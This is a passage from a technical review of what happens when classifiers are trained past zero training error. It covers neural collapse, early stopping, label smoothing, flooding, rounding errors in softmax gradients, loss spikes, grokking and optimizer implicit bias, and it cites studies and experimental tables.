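A more collapsed checkpoint is usually a later one, so something else that changes during training could have caused the worse transfer. This uncertainty matters less for deciding when to stop, because the extra training hurt transfer whatever the cause. The experiment is a hard test of transfer, though, because the new task depends on exactly the distinctions that training on the original labels taught the network to ignore. Losing within-class detail may also make a network's confidence harder to correct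 afterwards.

### What the replies establish

The lack of collapse on test images is consistent with Papyan and colleagues' accuracy results, because a new photograph only has to land closer to its own class mean than to the others for the network to classify it correctly. They also measured the fourth property on test images and found that the network's answers increasingly agreed with the nearest-mean rule.

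*Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers a theoretical reason for the accuracy gains. When the network first classifies every training example correctly, the features of each class are still spread out, and some lie close to the decision boundary. Further training moves the features toward their class means, which enlarges the smallest margin. Gao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the test error that tightens as the margins between classes grow.

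But this bound uses raw margins, which can grow simply because the weights get larger. It also assumes a fixed upper limit on the margins the network can produce, an assumption that would eventually fail if the weights kept growing without limit. The bound therefore supports longer training only to the extent that the normalized margin grows.

Another experiment in the same paper counts against using collapse to predict accuracy. Gao and colleagues fixed the last layer's weights as a simplex and trained only the features. They repeated the run ten times with the same random seed, changing only which corner of the simplex each class was assigned to. In another ten runs, they rotated the simplex. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly and collapsed, but their test accuracies differed substantially. The differences appeared on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three architectures.

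The corners of an exact simplex are interchangeable, so its geometry can't explain why one assignment of classes to corners is better than another. Gao and colleagues suggest that some assignments suit the images better, for example by letting the network keep cats closer to dogs than to trucks. Whatever the reason, two networks can have equally collapsed training features and still generalize differently.

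### Units that go silent for whole classes

Collapse also changes which units in a network are active. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected ReLU networks on four image datasets. For each class, they counted the dead units in the last hidden layer, meaning those that output zero for every training example in the class.

| Dataset | Dead units per class at initialization | At an intermediate checkpoint | Late in training |
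|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19% | 14% | 26% |
| FashionMNIST | 21% | 10% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14% | 3% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 6% | 56% |

Most of these units were dead for some classes and active for others. On CIFAR-100 this was true of all but one of the layer's 4,096 units.

The simplex may explain why units fall silent for whole classes. ReLU outputs are never negative, so two class means can be perpendicular only if no unit is active in both. If all K class means are perpendicular to one another and equally long, subtracting their overall mean turns them into an exact simplex. A ReLU network can therefore reach the simplex by silencing units for whole classes. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto mention a similar explanation but did not test it. They used only squared error and ReLU units, and did not measure whether the silent units help or harm the network on new data.

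### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, so each token in its vocabulary is a class. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers expect collapse, and language models break all of them:

- A simplex of K classes requires at least K − 1 feature dimensions. Wu and Papyan's models had 29,233 classes and at most 1,024 dimensions.
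- The classes should be equally common, but some tokens are far more frequent than others.
- The same input should always have the same label. In TinyStories, the collection of children's stories that they used, more than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows only about three quarters of the time.
- Training should continue past zero error. Most language models see their data only a few times and never get there.

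The third condition matters even with unlimited training. The best prediction gives a comma a probability of about 0.75 after "Once upon a time", but a comma may be almost certain in another context. If the features before every comma were identical, the last layer would have to assign the same probabilities in both contexts. Full collapse would therefore raise the loss, although it lowers the regularized loss for an image classifier with consistent labels.

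Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models to see how much of neural collapse appears. In larger models with more training, within-class variation fell, the class means spread more evenly over a sphere, and the models more often predicted the class with the nearest mean. The last layer's weights did not align with the class means. Most of these measures improved along with the validation loss.

Model size could explain such a correlation, so Wu and Papyan also compared 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule accounted for 49% of the variance in validation loss, and within-class variation for 19%. The result links partial collapse to better predictions, but it isn't evidence about late training because each copy trained for only one epoch.

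The trend in within-class variation needs particular caution because Wu and Papyan divided the variation by the fourth power of the distance between class means, which makes the result depend on the overall scale of the features. Abrahao had earlier used a measure of this form and found a 145-fold improvement from the smallest to the largest model in one family, but a factor of 64 came from the larger number of feature dimensions. With a measure that doesn't depend on scale, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

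Abrahao then examined 14 trained language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Differences between contexts that precede the same token made up 79–91% of the total feature variance in 13 of the models and 69% in the other. This share did not shrink consistently with model size, so there is little sign that larger models are closer to collapse.

The paper also groups tokens into categories and proves that the features within a category can't all shrink to one point if context affects which token comes next. For a category of two tokens, the bound is

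D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

D is the average squared distance of the features from their mean, and q̄ is the average probability of the first token, given that one of the two comes next. I measures how much the context reveals about which of the two it is, and R is an upper limit on the distance between their weight vectors. If the tokens are equally common and context almost determines which one comes next, I is about 0.69 and D must be at least about 2.8/R². The proof relies on a limit to how much a small change in the features can change the probabilities. The bound is a conjecture for larger categories. It also doesn't exclude the possibility that each token has its own single point, which the comma example rules out.

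Two studies from 2026 differ on what happens to such categories as training continues. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial languages in which every input had one correct label. In the simplest language, the label combined a color and a shape, such as "red circle". Early in training, classes that shared a color or a shape had similar features, although the loss did not reward this. After 10,000 epochs, much of that similarity had disappeared and the features had moved toward the simplex, especially in the larger models.

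Abrahao found a different outcome in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Differences between categories grew to 15–21% of the variance within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes, the share later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. A model from another family, OLMo-2, followed a similar path. Training on the artificial languages repeated the same data many times, with one correct answer per input, while the real models trained on ambiguous text that was mostly new at each step. Pythia's predictions kept improving throughout, whether the category differences were shrinking or growing.

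## The case for stopping early or giving the loss a finite target

Wu and colleagues build their case against late training on a linear model whose true probabilities are known. Each input x is a random Gaussian vector, and a fixed weight vector w* determines the chance of each label:

Pr(y = 1 | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x)).

Logistic regression uses the same formula for its predictions, so no classifier can do better than w*. The scores from w* are typically moderate, so the labels are noisy. At a score of 1, for example, the label is 1 with probability 0.73.

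The training set is still almost surely separable if the inputs vary in at least n dimensions, where n is the number of examples. The input vectors are then linearly independent, so the n equations w·x_i = y_i have a solution for any choice of labels y_i = ±1. This solution gives every example a margin of 1, including those that received the less likely label for their input.

Because the weights grow without limit, the predicted probability for almost every new input goes to 0 or 1, while the true probability stays in between. Wu and colleagues define calibration error as the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. They prove that in the limit this error is at least e^(−Cs), where s is the standard deviation of w*·x and C is a constant. The expected loss on new data goes to infinity, because the loss on each mistake grows with the weights.

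### Stopping at the loss of the true weights

The proposed remedy is to stop when the training loss first falls to the level that w* itself has on the training data. This keeps the weights short. For gradient descent that starts at zero with a small enough step size η, Wu and colleagues show that after t steps

‖w_t − w*‖²/(2ηt) + 𝓛(w_t) ≤ 𝓛(w*) + ‖w*‖²/(2ηt),

where 𝓛 is the training loss. Just before the stopping point, 𝓛(w_t) is still at least 𝓛(w*), so the inequality leaves ‖w_t − w*‖ ≤ ‖w*‖. The weights are then at most twice as long as the true ones.

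With this rule, or a variant for true weights of infinite length, the expected loss approaches the best possible value as the sample grows. Calibration and accuracy follow, because

excess error ≤ 2 √(calibration error) ≤ √2 · √(excess loss),

where "excess" means the amount above what w* achieves.

Wu and colleagues also simulated a problem with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions. The variance of the ith input coordinate was 1/i². The first 100 coordinates of w* were 1 and the rest were 0. When gradient descent was stopped at a suitable time, both the loss and the error on new data were close to their best possible values. Both rose again as gradient descent began to fit every training label.

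### Mistakes as well as probabilities

Soudry and colleagues also expect the validation loss to rise late in training, so the disagreement is about the validation error, which growing weights alone can't raise.

Wu and colleagues also prove a result about interpolating classifiers, which fit every training label. The result applies when the label depends on only a few directions of the input and the number of dimensions grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of training examples. With high probability, every interpolating classifier then has an excess error of at least a constant divided by √(log n), whichever optimizer produced it. Halving this bound requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Reaching a small excess error therefore takes exponentially many examples, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many.

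Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, extend this to data in two Gaussian clusters, where each label is flipped with a fixed probability. They stop training when the norm of the weights is four times that of the best classifier. If the variances of the input directions decay quickly enough, no learning method has a worst-case excess error that shrinks at a faster rate than theirs.

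When the i-th variance falls as 1/i², the excess error with early stopping shrinks as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training examples. The excess error of interpolating classifiers in about n log n dimensions shrinks no faster than 1/log n. Going from a thousand examples to a million therefore divides the early-stopping rate by 100 but only halves the lower bound for interpolation. In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and 10% of labels flipped, the excess error first fell and then rose as training approached interpolation.

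Both stopping rules depend on w*, which an engineer doesn't know. Buna and colleagues call theirs an "existence result", and Wu and colleagues describe their theorem as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time. An engineer can approximate the tuning with held-out data, but these theorems don't establish how close the result will be.

### Stopping time as a penalty on the weights

Early stopping has much the same effect as L2 regularization, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. With this penalty, as with weight decay, the objective has a finite minimizer, u_λ. Wu and colleagues match t steps of size η with λ = 1/(ηt), so doubling the number of steps corresponds to halving λ. For example, a thousand steps of size 0.1 correspond to λ = 0.01.

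For any smooth convex loss and a small enough step size, they prove that

‖w_t − u_λ‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2.

The angle between the vectors is therefore at most π/4, or 45 degrees, since at any wider angle every point on the line through u_λ would be too far from w_t. The length of w_t is also between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of u_λ. These limits hold at every stopping time, but they are loose, and two classifiers 45 degrees apart can disagree on many inputs.

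On separable data, the angle between the two solutions goes to zero as training continues and the penalty shrinks. The distance between them also goes to zero if the support vectors span the same space as all the training inputs. Otherwise the distance can grow without limit, as Wu and colleagues show with an example that has only two training points.

In linear regression, the penalized method is called ridge regression. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor, while ridge can be much worse than stopped gradient descent, even with the best penalty. In the experiments of *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025), however, the lowest errors of the two methods were close in every setting, and neither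 method was consistently better.

### When label noise makes stopping worthwhile

The theorems for and against long training mostly apply to different kinds of data. Wu and colleagues accept that classical margin theory supports training indefinitely when the inputs are low-dimensional, the labels have little noise and the margin is wide. Their own argument applies only when there is a constant amount of noise and at least as many dimensions as examples. But other work has found special high-dimensional cases in which the max-margin classifier predicts well.

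Label noise alone doesn't settle whether the error will rise. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* works out an exact condition for kernel models, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. A fraction ε of the training labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. When there are many dimensions, the similarity measure behaves like the sum of two parts. One part, of strength μ₁², learns the shared rule. The other, of strength μ⋆², lets the model fit each training example separately. Early stopping lowers the test error exactly when

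μ⋆²/μ₁² < π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

With 20% random labels, the right-hand side is about 1.45. If the ratio is at least this large, the test error keeps falling until the model fits the training data perfectly, because the model can fit the random labels without disturbing its predictions elsewhere. When the ratio exactly equals the threshold, the fully trained model has a lower test error than any other kernel model in the family, no matter when that model's training stops. But this theory uses squared error, so it doesn't cover the unlimited growth in confidence that cross-entropy causes.

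The same paper tests real networks on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, made up of 5,600 correctly labeled cats and dogs and 1,400 automobiles labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small or shallow networks became worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Large, deep networks made the fewest mistakes after they had fitted every random label, and further training did little harm. The pattern held with cross-entropy, with other optimizers and with up to 80% random labels. When the random labels were on cats and dogs instead, some deep networks trained on squared error got visibly worse late in training.

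This is strong evidence against assuming that a large image network needs early stopping to limit its mistakes. But the experiments measured error and not calibration, so they don't weaken the case for stopping early when someone will use the network's probabilities.

### Label smoothing

Instead of choosing when to stop, an engineer can change the loss so that it no longer rewards unlimited confidence. Label smoothing does this by moving a small part of the target probability to the other classes. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) give the target for class k as

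(1 − α) y_k + α/K,

where K is the number of classes and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so the best gap between the correct logit and each of the others is

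log(0.91/0.01) = log 91 ≈ 4.5.

If the network becomes more confident than the target, the gradient on the correct logit changes sign and gradient descent lowers that logit. The loss has a minimum of about 0.50, which the network reaches at finite logits. In general, for K classes and smoothing α, the gap between the correct logit and the others at the minimum is log(1 + K(1 − α)/α). For 1,000 classes the gap is 9.1, although the target confidence is still about 90%, because the remaining 10% is spread over 999 classes.

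Müller and colleagues found that smoothing improved calibration. It reduced the ECE from 0.150 to 0.024 for a network trained on CIFAR-100, from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet, and from 0.056 to 0.019 for a translation model. Accuracy on the image datasets changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which rescales a network's logits after training, gave networks trained without smoothing a slightly lower ECE than smoothing did in all three cases. The smoothed translation model was better calibrated and its translations scored higher, but its loss was worse because it assigned lower probabilities to the correct words.

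A finite target also doesn't stop neural collapse. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) trained networks for 800 epochs on three image datasets and found that label smoothing, although it limits the scale of the outputs, made the features collapse faster and further. For any given confidence in the correct class, the smoothed loss is lowest when all the wrong classes are equally likely, which favors the symmetric simplex that collapse produces.

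Label smoothing can make a network a worse teacher in distillation, where a second network, the student, learns from the first one's outputs. A network trained without smoothing may assign a slightly higher probability of "cat" to one photograph of a dog than to another, and these differences help the student. In an experiment on MNIST digits, Müller and colleagues trained one teacher with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and another with label smoothing. The smoothed teacher was more accurate, with an error of 0.59% against 0.67%, but its student was less accurate, with an error of 0.91% against 0.74%.

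Label smoothing can also worsen the ranking of answers by confidence. A medical system that answers only when it is confident, and passes other cases to a doctor, needs its correct answers to have higher confidence than its mistakes. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested this on ImageNet photographs combined with sketches of the same classes. They kept the most confident 10% of answers, 9,088 in all. An ordinary network got 168 wrong, compared with 470 for a network trained with α = 0.1 and 905 for one with α = 0.3.

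Xia and colleagues trace the problem to the extra gradient that smoothing puts on the highest logit,

α(1 − P_error) − α/K,

where P_error is the true probability that the answer is wrong. Smoothing pushes the logit down harder when the answer is likely to be right, so correct answers lose some of their lead in confidence. Dividing the highest logit by the overall size of the logits largely repaired the ranking for smoothed networks but had little effect on ordinary ones.

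*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related fault in label smoothing. When the network misclassifies a training example, smoothing still pushes down the correct class's logit, which is already too low. The paper proposes penalizing the highest logit instead, whichever class it belongs to. On ImageNet, accuracy was 74.21% without smoothing, 75.91% with label smoothing and 76.12% with MaxSup. The fault disappears when the training error is zero, so it matters mainly before late training.

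*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, made several open models overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Smoothing reduced the calibration error with almost no change in accuracy. It helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model more than the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. Many memory-saving implementations of cross-entropy don't support smoothed targets over a large vocabulary, so Huang and colleagues wrote their own.

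### Flooding

Flooding sets a floor under the training loss directly. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, replace the loss J with

|J − b| + b,

where b > 0 is the flood level. The resulting update for weights w and step size η is

w ← w − η · sign(J − b) · ∇J.

Flooding is ordinary gradient descent while the training loss is above the flood level b. When the loss falls below b, the gradient's sign flips and the update raises the loss, so the loss hovers around b as training continues. If every example had a loss of 0.1, the network's confidence in each correct answer would be e^(−0.1), or about 90%. A network can therefore keep its training error at zero under flooding, and in the experiments this was often possible at the best flood level.

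Ishida and colleagues first tested flooding on synthetic datasets with 100 training examples. The table shows the average test accuracy over ten trials when 10% of the labels were flipped.

| Dataset | Neither method | Early stopping | Flooding | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 78.4% | 81.1% | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| Spiral | 82.4% | 84.5% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| Sinusoid | 78.5% | 83.9% | 85.8% | 85.1% |

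Flooding alone beat early stopping alone on all three datasets. The best flood level rose with label noise. On the spiral data, it averaged 0.03 with 1% of labels flipped and 0.24 with 10% flipped. This makes sense because noisier labels raise the loss that no model can avoid on new data.

On standard image datasets without added noise, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.05% to 89.61% with data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images), but fell from 75.38% to 75.31% without it. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by 0.32 points with augmentation and fell by 0.17 points without it.

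The main drawback of flooding is having to search for the flood level b. Ishida and colleagues tried every level from 0 to 0.50 in steps of 0.01 on the synthetic data, which takes 51 training runs, and 11 levels on the image datasets. They chose the level by validation accuracy, so flooding needs held-out data just as early stopping does.

Flooding also controls only the average loss, as *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* (2023) points out. An average of 0.1 could mean a loss of 0.1 on every example, or almost zero on 99 examples and 10 on the hundredth. In the second case, the network is nearly certain of every answer, including the wrong one. Label smoothing avoids this because it sets a target for each example.

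A variant called iFlood applies the same loss floor to each example separately. *AdaFlood* (2023) argues that a single level suits clean CIFAR-10 better than harder or mislabeled data, and sets each example's level according to its difficulty. Hard and mislabeled examples then keep a higher loss, but the loss on easy ones can again approach zero, so their margins can keep growing.

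## The case that optimizer settings decide what happens late in training

Theorems about late training usually describe an idealized run with exact arithmetic, no weight decay and unlimited time. Real computers round numbers, and engineers use weight decay, small batches and optimizers such as Adam. These settings can stop the margin from growing, or turn the weights in a different direction, long before a run gets near its theoretical limit. Whether extra epochs help or harm may therefore depend on the settings.

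### How rounding removes part of the gradient

At margin m, the gradient on the correct logit is the softmax probability, 1/(1 + e^−m), minus 1. When m is large, e^−m is so small that 1 + e^−m rounds to exactly 1, so the computed loss and the computed gradient on the correct logit are both zero. This rounding causes the cutoffs at margins of about 5.5 in bf16 and 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic. Barron and colleagues put the cutoff in 64-bit arithmetic at about 36.7.

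Past the cutoff, standard code rounds the gradient on the correct logit to zero. The gradients on the wrong logits stay nonzero, because the code computes them without adding a tiny number to 1. The gradients therefore no longer add up to zero, as they would in exact arithmetic, and gradient descent keeps pushing the wrong logits down without pushing the correct one up. For example, if the correct logit is 9 and the two wrong ones are −9, the margin is 17.3 and the exact gradient on the correct logit is about −3 × 10^−8, but standard 32-bit code returns zero.

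Barron and colleagues avoid the error by writing the gradient as −e^−m/(1 + e^−m). This is algebraically the same, but it keeps the small number in the numerator, where rounding doesn't erase it. Comparing runs with the standard and corrected code shows which effects of late training come from rounding alone.

Rounding also affects losses with a finite minimum. In distillation, a student that starts as an exact copy of its teacher is already at the minimum, so its gradient should be zero. In bf16, standard code produces a gradient of about 0.001 instead. In an experiment by Barron and colleagues, Adam amplified this error until the student drifted from its teacher and lost test accuracy.

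### Where weight decay stops the margin

With weight decay, Adam updates each weight w_i by

w_i ← w_i − η ( a_i / (√s_i + ε) + λ w_i ),

where η is the learning rate, a_i is a running average of the weight's gradient, s_i is a running average of the squared gradient, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

If the gradient g_i is steady, the fraction equals g_i/(|g_i| + ε). As long as |g_i| is far above ε, the fraction is close to 1 or −1 however small the gradient is, so Adam keeps enlarging the margin after plain gradient descent has almost stopped. When |g_i| falls below ε, the fraction becomes roughly g_i/ε and shrinks with the gradient. Weight decay doesn't shrink with the gradient, so it balances the Adam step when |g_i| ≈ ελ|w_i|. Since the gradient is proportional to e^−m, the margin levels off near log(1/ε).

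Barron and colleagues tested this prediction on a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 31, with λ = 1. The table shows the results in 32-bit arithmetic.

| ε | Predicted margin, log(1/ε) | Final margin, corrected code | Final margin, standard code | Test accuracy, corrected code | Test accuracy, standard code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−8 | 18.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 | 100.0% | 94.3% |
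| 10^−12 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 15.1 | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| 10^−16 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 12.7 | 99.0% | 96.5% |

The prediction leaves out λ and the size of the weights. The balance condition implies that cutting λ tenfold would raise the final margin by log 10, or about 2.3, if the weights stayed the same size.

The default ε of 10^−8 is an unlucky choice for 32-bit training with standard code. It puts the balance point at 18.4, just above the rounding cutoff of 16.6, so the margin reaches the cutoff first. With ε = 10^−7, the balance point is 16.1, so the margin settles before reaching the cutoff.

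### Loss spikes

After a network has fitted its training data, the loss sometimes jumps from almost zero to a high value, recovers and jumps again. Researchers call this the slingshot mechanism. Barron and colleagues explain it in four steps:

1. Every example in the batch passes the rounding cutoff, so the gradients almost vanish.
2. Adam's running average of squared gradients, s_i, decays toward zero.
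3. Weight decay, or the leftover gradients on the wrong logits, pulls a few examples back below the cutoff, and their full gradients suddenly return.
4. Adam divides these gradients by the tiny √s_i + ε, which produces a huge step.

In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured such a step and found that the typical update in the last layer rose from about 0.00001 to 0.0004. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic and everything else in 32-bit removed the spikes. Raising Adam's ε to 10^−5, which limits how much Adam can amplify a gradient, also removed them.

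Liu and colleagues also explain why the weights grow quickly before a spike. The leftover gradients push the average of the classes' weight vectors away from the average feature vector, which pushes the average feature vector further in the opposite direction. If the features have already collapsed to one point per class, both averages grow exponentially. On CIFAR-10, four kinds of network spiked in all 20 runs. A fifth, ResNet18, did not, apparently because its wrong-class probabilities fell too fast for the feedback to build up.

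A spike can do lasting damage to test accuracy. Barron and colleagues trained a two-layer network without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97. Test accuracy had climbed to 61% when the margins reached the cutoff, around step 1,250. A single spike then cut it to 23%. With the corrected code, the network passed that point without a spike and reached 85%. Both runs used the same data, optimizer and mathematical loss, so the drop came from rounding error rather than overfitting.

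This experiment used an extreme ε of 10^−16, and Barron and colleagues say such large margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. Small batches also make spikes less likely. When Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on batches of 256, about half the examples had a loss of exactly zero after a million steps, but the others kept Adam's running averages from decaying. There were no spikes, although the logits still grew unusually fast.

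Rounding instead limited logit growth in a language model with 110 million parameters. About 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, mostly in predictable phrases such as "example.org". After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 498 when the loss was computed in 64-bit arithmetic and 183 in 32-bit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the very unequal frequencies of words, which make the logits grow in a direction that rounding happens to restrain.

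### Grokking

The clearest gains from late training come from grokking, in which a network fits its training data, performs badly on test data for a long time and then improves suddenly. Researchers usually study it with modular arithmetic. In one standard task, the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested them on the rest.

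They argue that the delay occurs because most of the gradient enlarges the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. After the networks had fitted the training data, the updates to their output layers mostly lengthened the existing weights (the cosine between the update and the weights was up to 0.9), which left little of each update to change the network's answers.

To test this, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of the gradient that lies along the weights w:

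∇_⊥ = ∇ − ((w·∇)/(w·w)) w.

With this change, a small transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 and reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no delay. This is strong evidence that logit scaling causes the delay in these tasks. It also suggests why weight decay reliably produces grokking. Weight decay opposes the scaling by shrinking the weights, but early in training, scaling up reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty. The rest of the gradient starts to dominate the updates only when the two effects balance.

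Without weight decay, many networks never grok. Prieto and colleagues found that the logits of these networks kept growing until rounding removed the gradients, at which point test accuracy stopped improving. This happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, and earlier with fewer training examples. On the smallest training sets, it happened before test accuracy had risen at all. They replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly, and called the result StableMax. With StableMax, the networks grokked without weight decay even though their weights grew much larger, so grokking does not require weights to shrink.

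In 2026 experiments, Barron and colleagues confirmed that rounding stalls grokking. Correcting the softmax code was enough to let test accuracy keep rising, so the network didn't need a different loss. On the modulo-31 task, the corrected softmax reached test accuracies of 99% to 100%, compared with about 96% to 97% for StableMax, whose margins grew into the thousands. Large margins alone don't prevent generalization, since the corrected runs reached 99% test accuracy with a margin of 36.8.

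According to Barron and colleagues, rounding causes the loss spikes, which seem to help only in some networks. Prieto and colleagues had suggested that spikes might protect a network from a complete loss of gradients, and Liu and colleagues found that in modular division each spike came with a jump in test accuracy, which eventually reached 100%. If a network rescales its features just before the output layer and has no weight decay, a spike lengthens the earlier weights without changing the outputs. Later steps are then smaller relative to the weights, as they would be with a lower learning rate. In the networks Barron and colleagues tested without such rescaling, the spikes slowed or reversed learning.

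Grokking also depends on how easily a network can memorize its data. The usual setup gives each number its own input, which makes every pair easy to memorize. When Prieto and colleagues replaced these inputs with random 14-digit binary codes, training and test accuracy rose together, with no late jump. A sudden late improvement in modular arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary image classifier would improve the same way with more training.

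### Drift toward flatter solutions

Noise in the gradients can keep a network's weights changing after it fits its data perfectly. Large networks have many perfect fits, which often form a continuous surface in the space of possible weights. With squared error, ordinary gradient descent stops when it reaches this surface. It keeps moving if an engineer adds label noise, a fresh random error in every target at every step. These errors average out over time, unlike the fixed wrong labels in a mislabeled dataset.

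A model with only two weights, a and b, shows what happens. Suppose that it predicts the product ab, the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. Every pair with ab = 1 is then a perfect fit. Let r be the prediction minus the noisy target. One step of size η changes the weights to

a − ηrb and b − ηra.

Squaring both updates and subtracting shows that each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r². Without noise, r is zero at a perfect fit and the weights stop changing. With an error of +σ or −σ in the target, r² is about σ², so a² − b² steadily shrinks and the weights move along the curve ab = 1 until they are equal. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, halving a² − b² takes about 7,000 steps.

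The weights end up at the flattest perfect fit, where small changes in the weights raise the loss least. A common measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. In this example it is a² + b², which is 9.1 when a = 3 and b = 1/3, and 2 when both weights are 1.

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc et al., 2019) described the effect for neural networks. The noise makes the weights jitter around the surface of perfect fits, at a distance of about √η. The jitter doesn't fully cancel because the surroundings are steeper in some places than in others, and what remains pushes the weights along the surface toward lower sharpness. This push is of order η² per step, so a substantial move takes about η^−2 steps. The original analysis covered only about η^−1.6 steps,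 in which the weights barely move. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extended the analysis to about η^−2 steps.

In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) prove that training with label noise comes close to a stationary point of

𝓛(w) + (ησ²/B) R(w),

where 𝓛 is the training loss, B is the batch size and R is a penalty on sharpness. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the sharpness measure above. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size therefore doubles the strength of the penalty, although neither setting appears in the loss that the engineer wrote down.

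Flatter solutions provably generalize better in at least one case. Li, Wang and Arora study a model learning a linear rule that depends on only κ of d inputs. Training with label noise requires on the order of κ log d examples, while gradient descent from a large starting point requires on the order of d. With 10 relevant inputs out of a million, that is roughly 140 examples versus a million, ignoring constants.

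Random batches alone do not have this effect. With squared error, the gradient of every example is zero at a perfect fit, so, as Damian and colleagues note, training on random batches without label noise stays stuck even at a poor solution. They extend their theorem to classification, but cross-entropy on clean, separable labels has no minimum at finite weights for the noise to act around. The theory therefore gives good support for the role of optimizer settings in long training with deliberate label noise, but much less for their role in training an ordinary classifier.

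### Which margin Adam and Muon enlarge

Plain gradient descent on a linear model approaches the largest margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights. Other optimizers use different measures of weight size, so they can lead to a different boundary. When ε is negligible, Adam uses little more than the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by about the same amount, so it favors a large margin relative to the max-norm, the size of the largest single weight.

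Suppose the training data are the point (3, 1) in the positive class and its mirror image, (−3, −1), in the negative class. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights along (3, 1), while sign-based steps move them along (1, 1). The direction (3, 1) has the larger Euclidean margin, 3.16 against 2.83, and (1, 1) has the larger max-norm margin, 4 against 3.33. Both directions classify the training data perfectly, but (3, 1) puts a new point at (1, −2) in the positive class, while (1, 1) puts it in the negative class.

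Earlier theorems showed that Adam on linear models maximizes the max-norm margin if ε is zero and the Euclidean margin if ε is positive. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* reconciles these conflicting results by following a single run with a small positive ε. Adam first nearly maximizes the max-norm margin. Once the gradients fall below ε, its steps become proportional to the gradient, as in plain gradient descent. By then the weight vector has a length of order log(1/ε), and the later steps add up so slowly that turning it toward the Euclidean solution takes far longer.

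The learning-rate schedule determines how much longer the optimizer takes to approach the best Euclidean margin than to start taking steps that resemble gradient descent. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, the steps start to resemble gradient descent after about (log(1/ε))² of them, while getting close to the best Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. Lowering ε from 10^−4 to 10^−8 therefore makes the first stage about four times longer but squares the time scale of the second. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, the length of the second stage grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. In simulations with ε = 10^−11, the steps already resembled gradient descent when more than 83% of the gap between the two kinds of solution remained.

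The late turn can improve or reduce accuracy on new data. If the new point at (1, −2) belongs to the positive class, Adam gets it wrong for a long time and then right, which looks like grokking. If it belongs to the negative class, Adam gets it right for a long time and then wrong. The training error stays at zero in both cases. These results cover linear models and gradients computed on the full dataset, so they don't give a step count for a real network.

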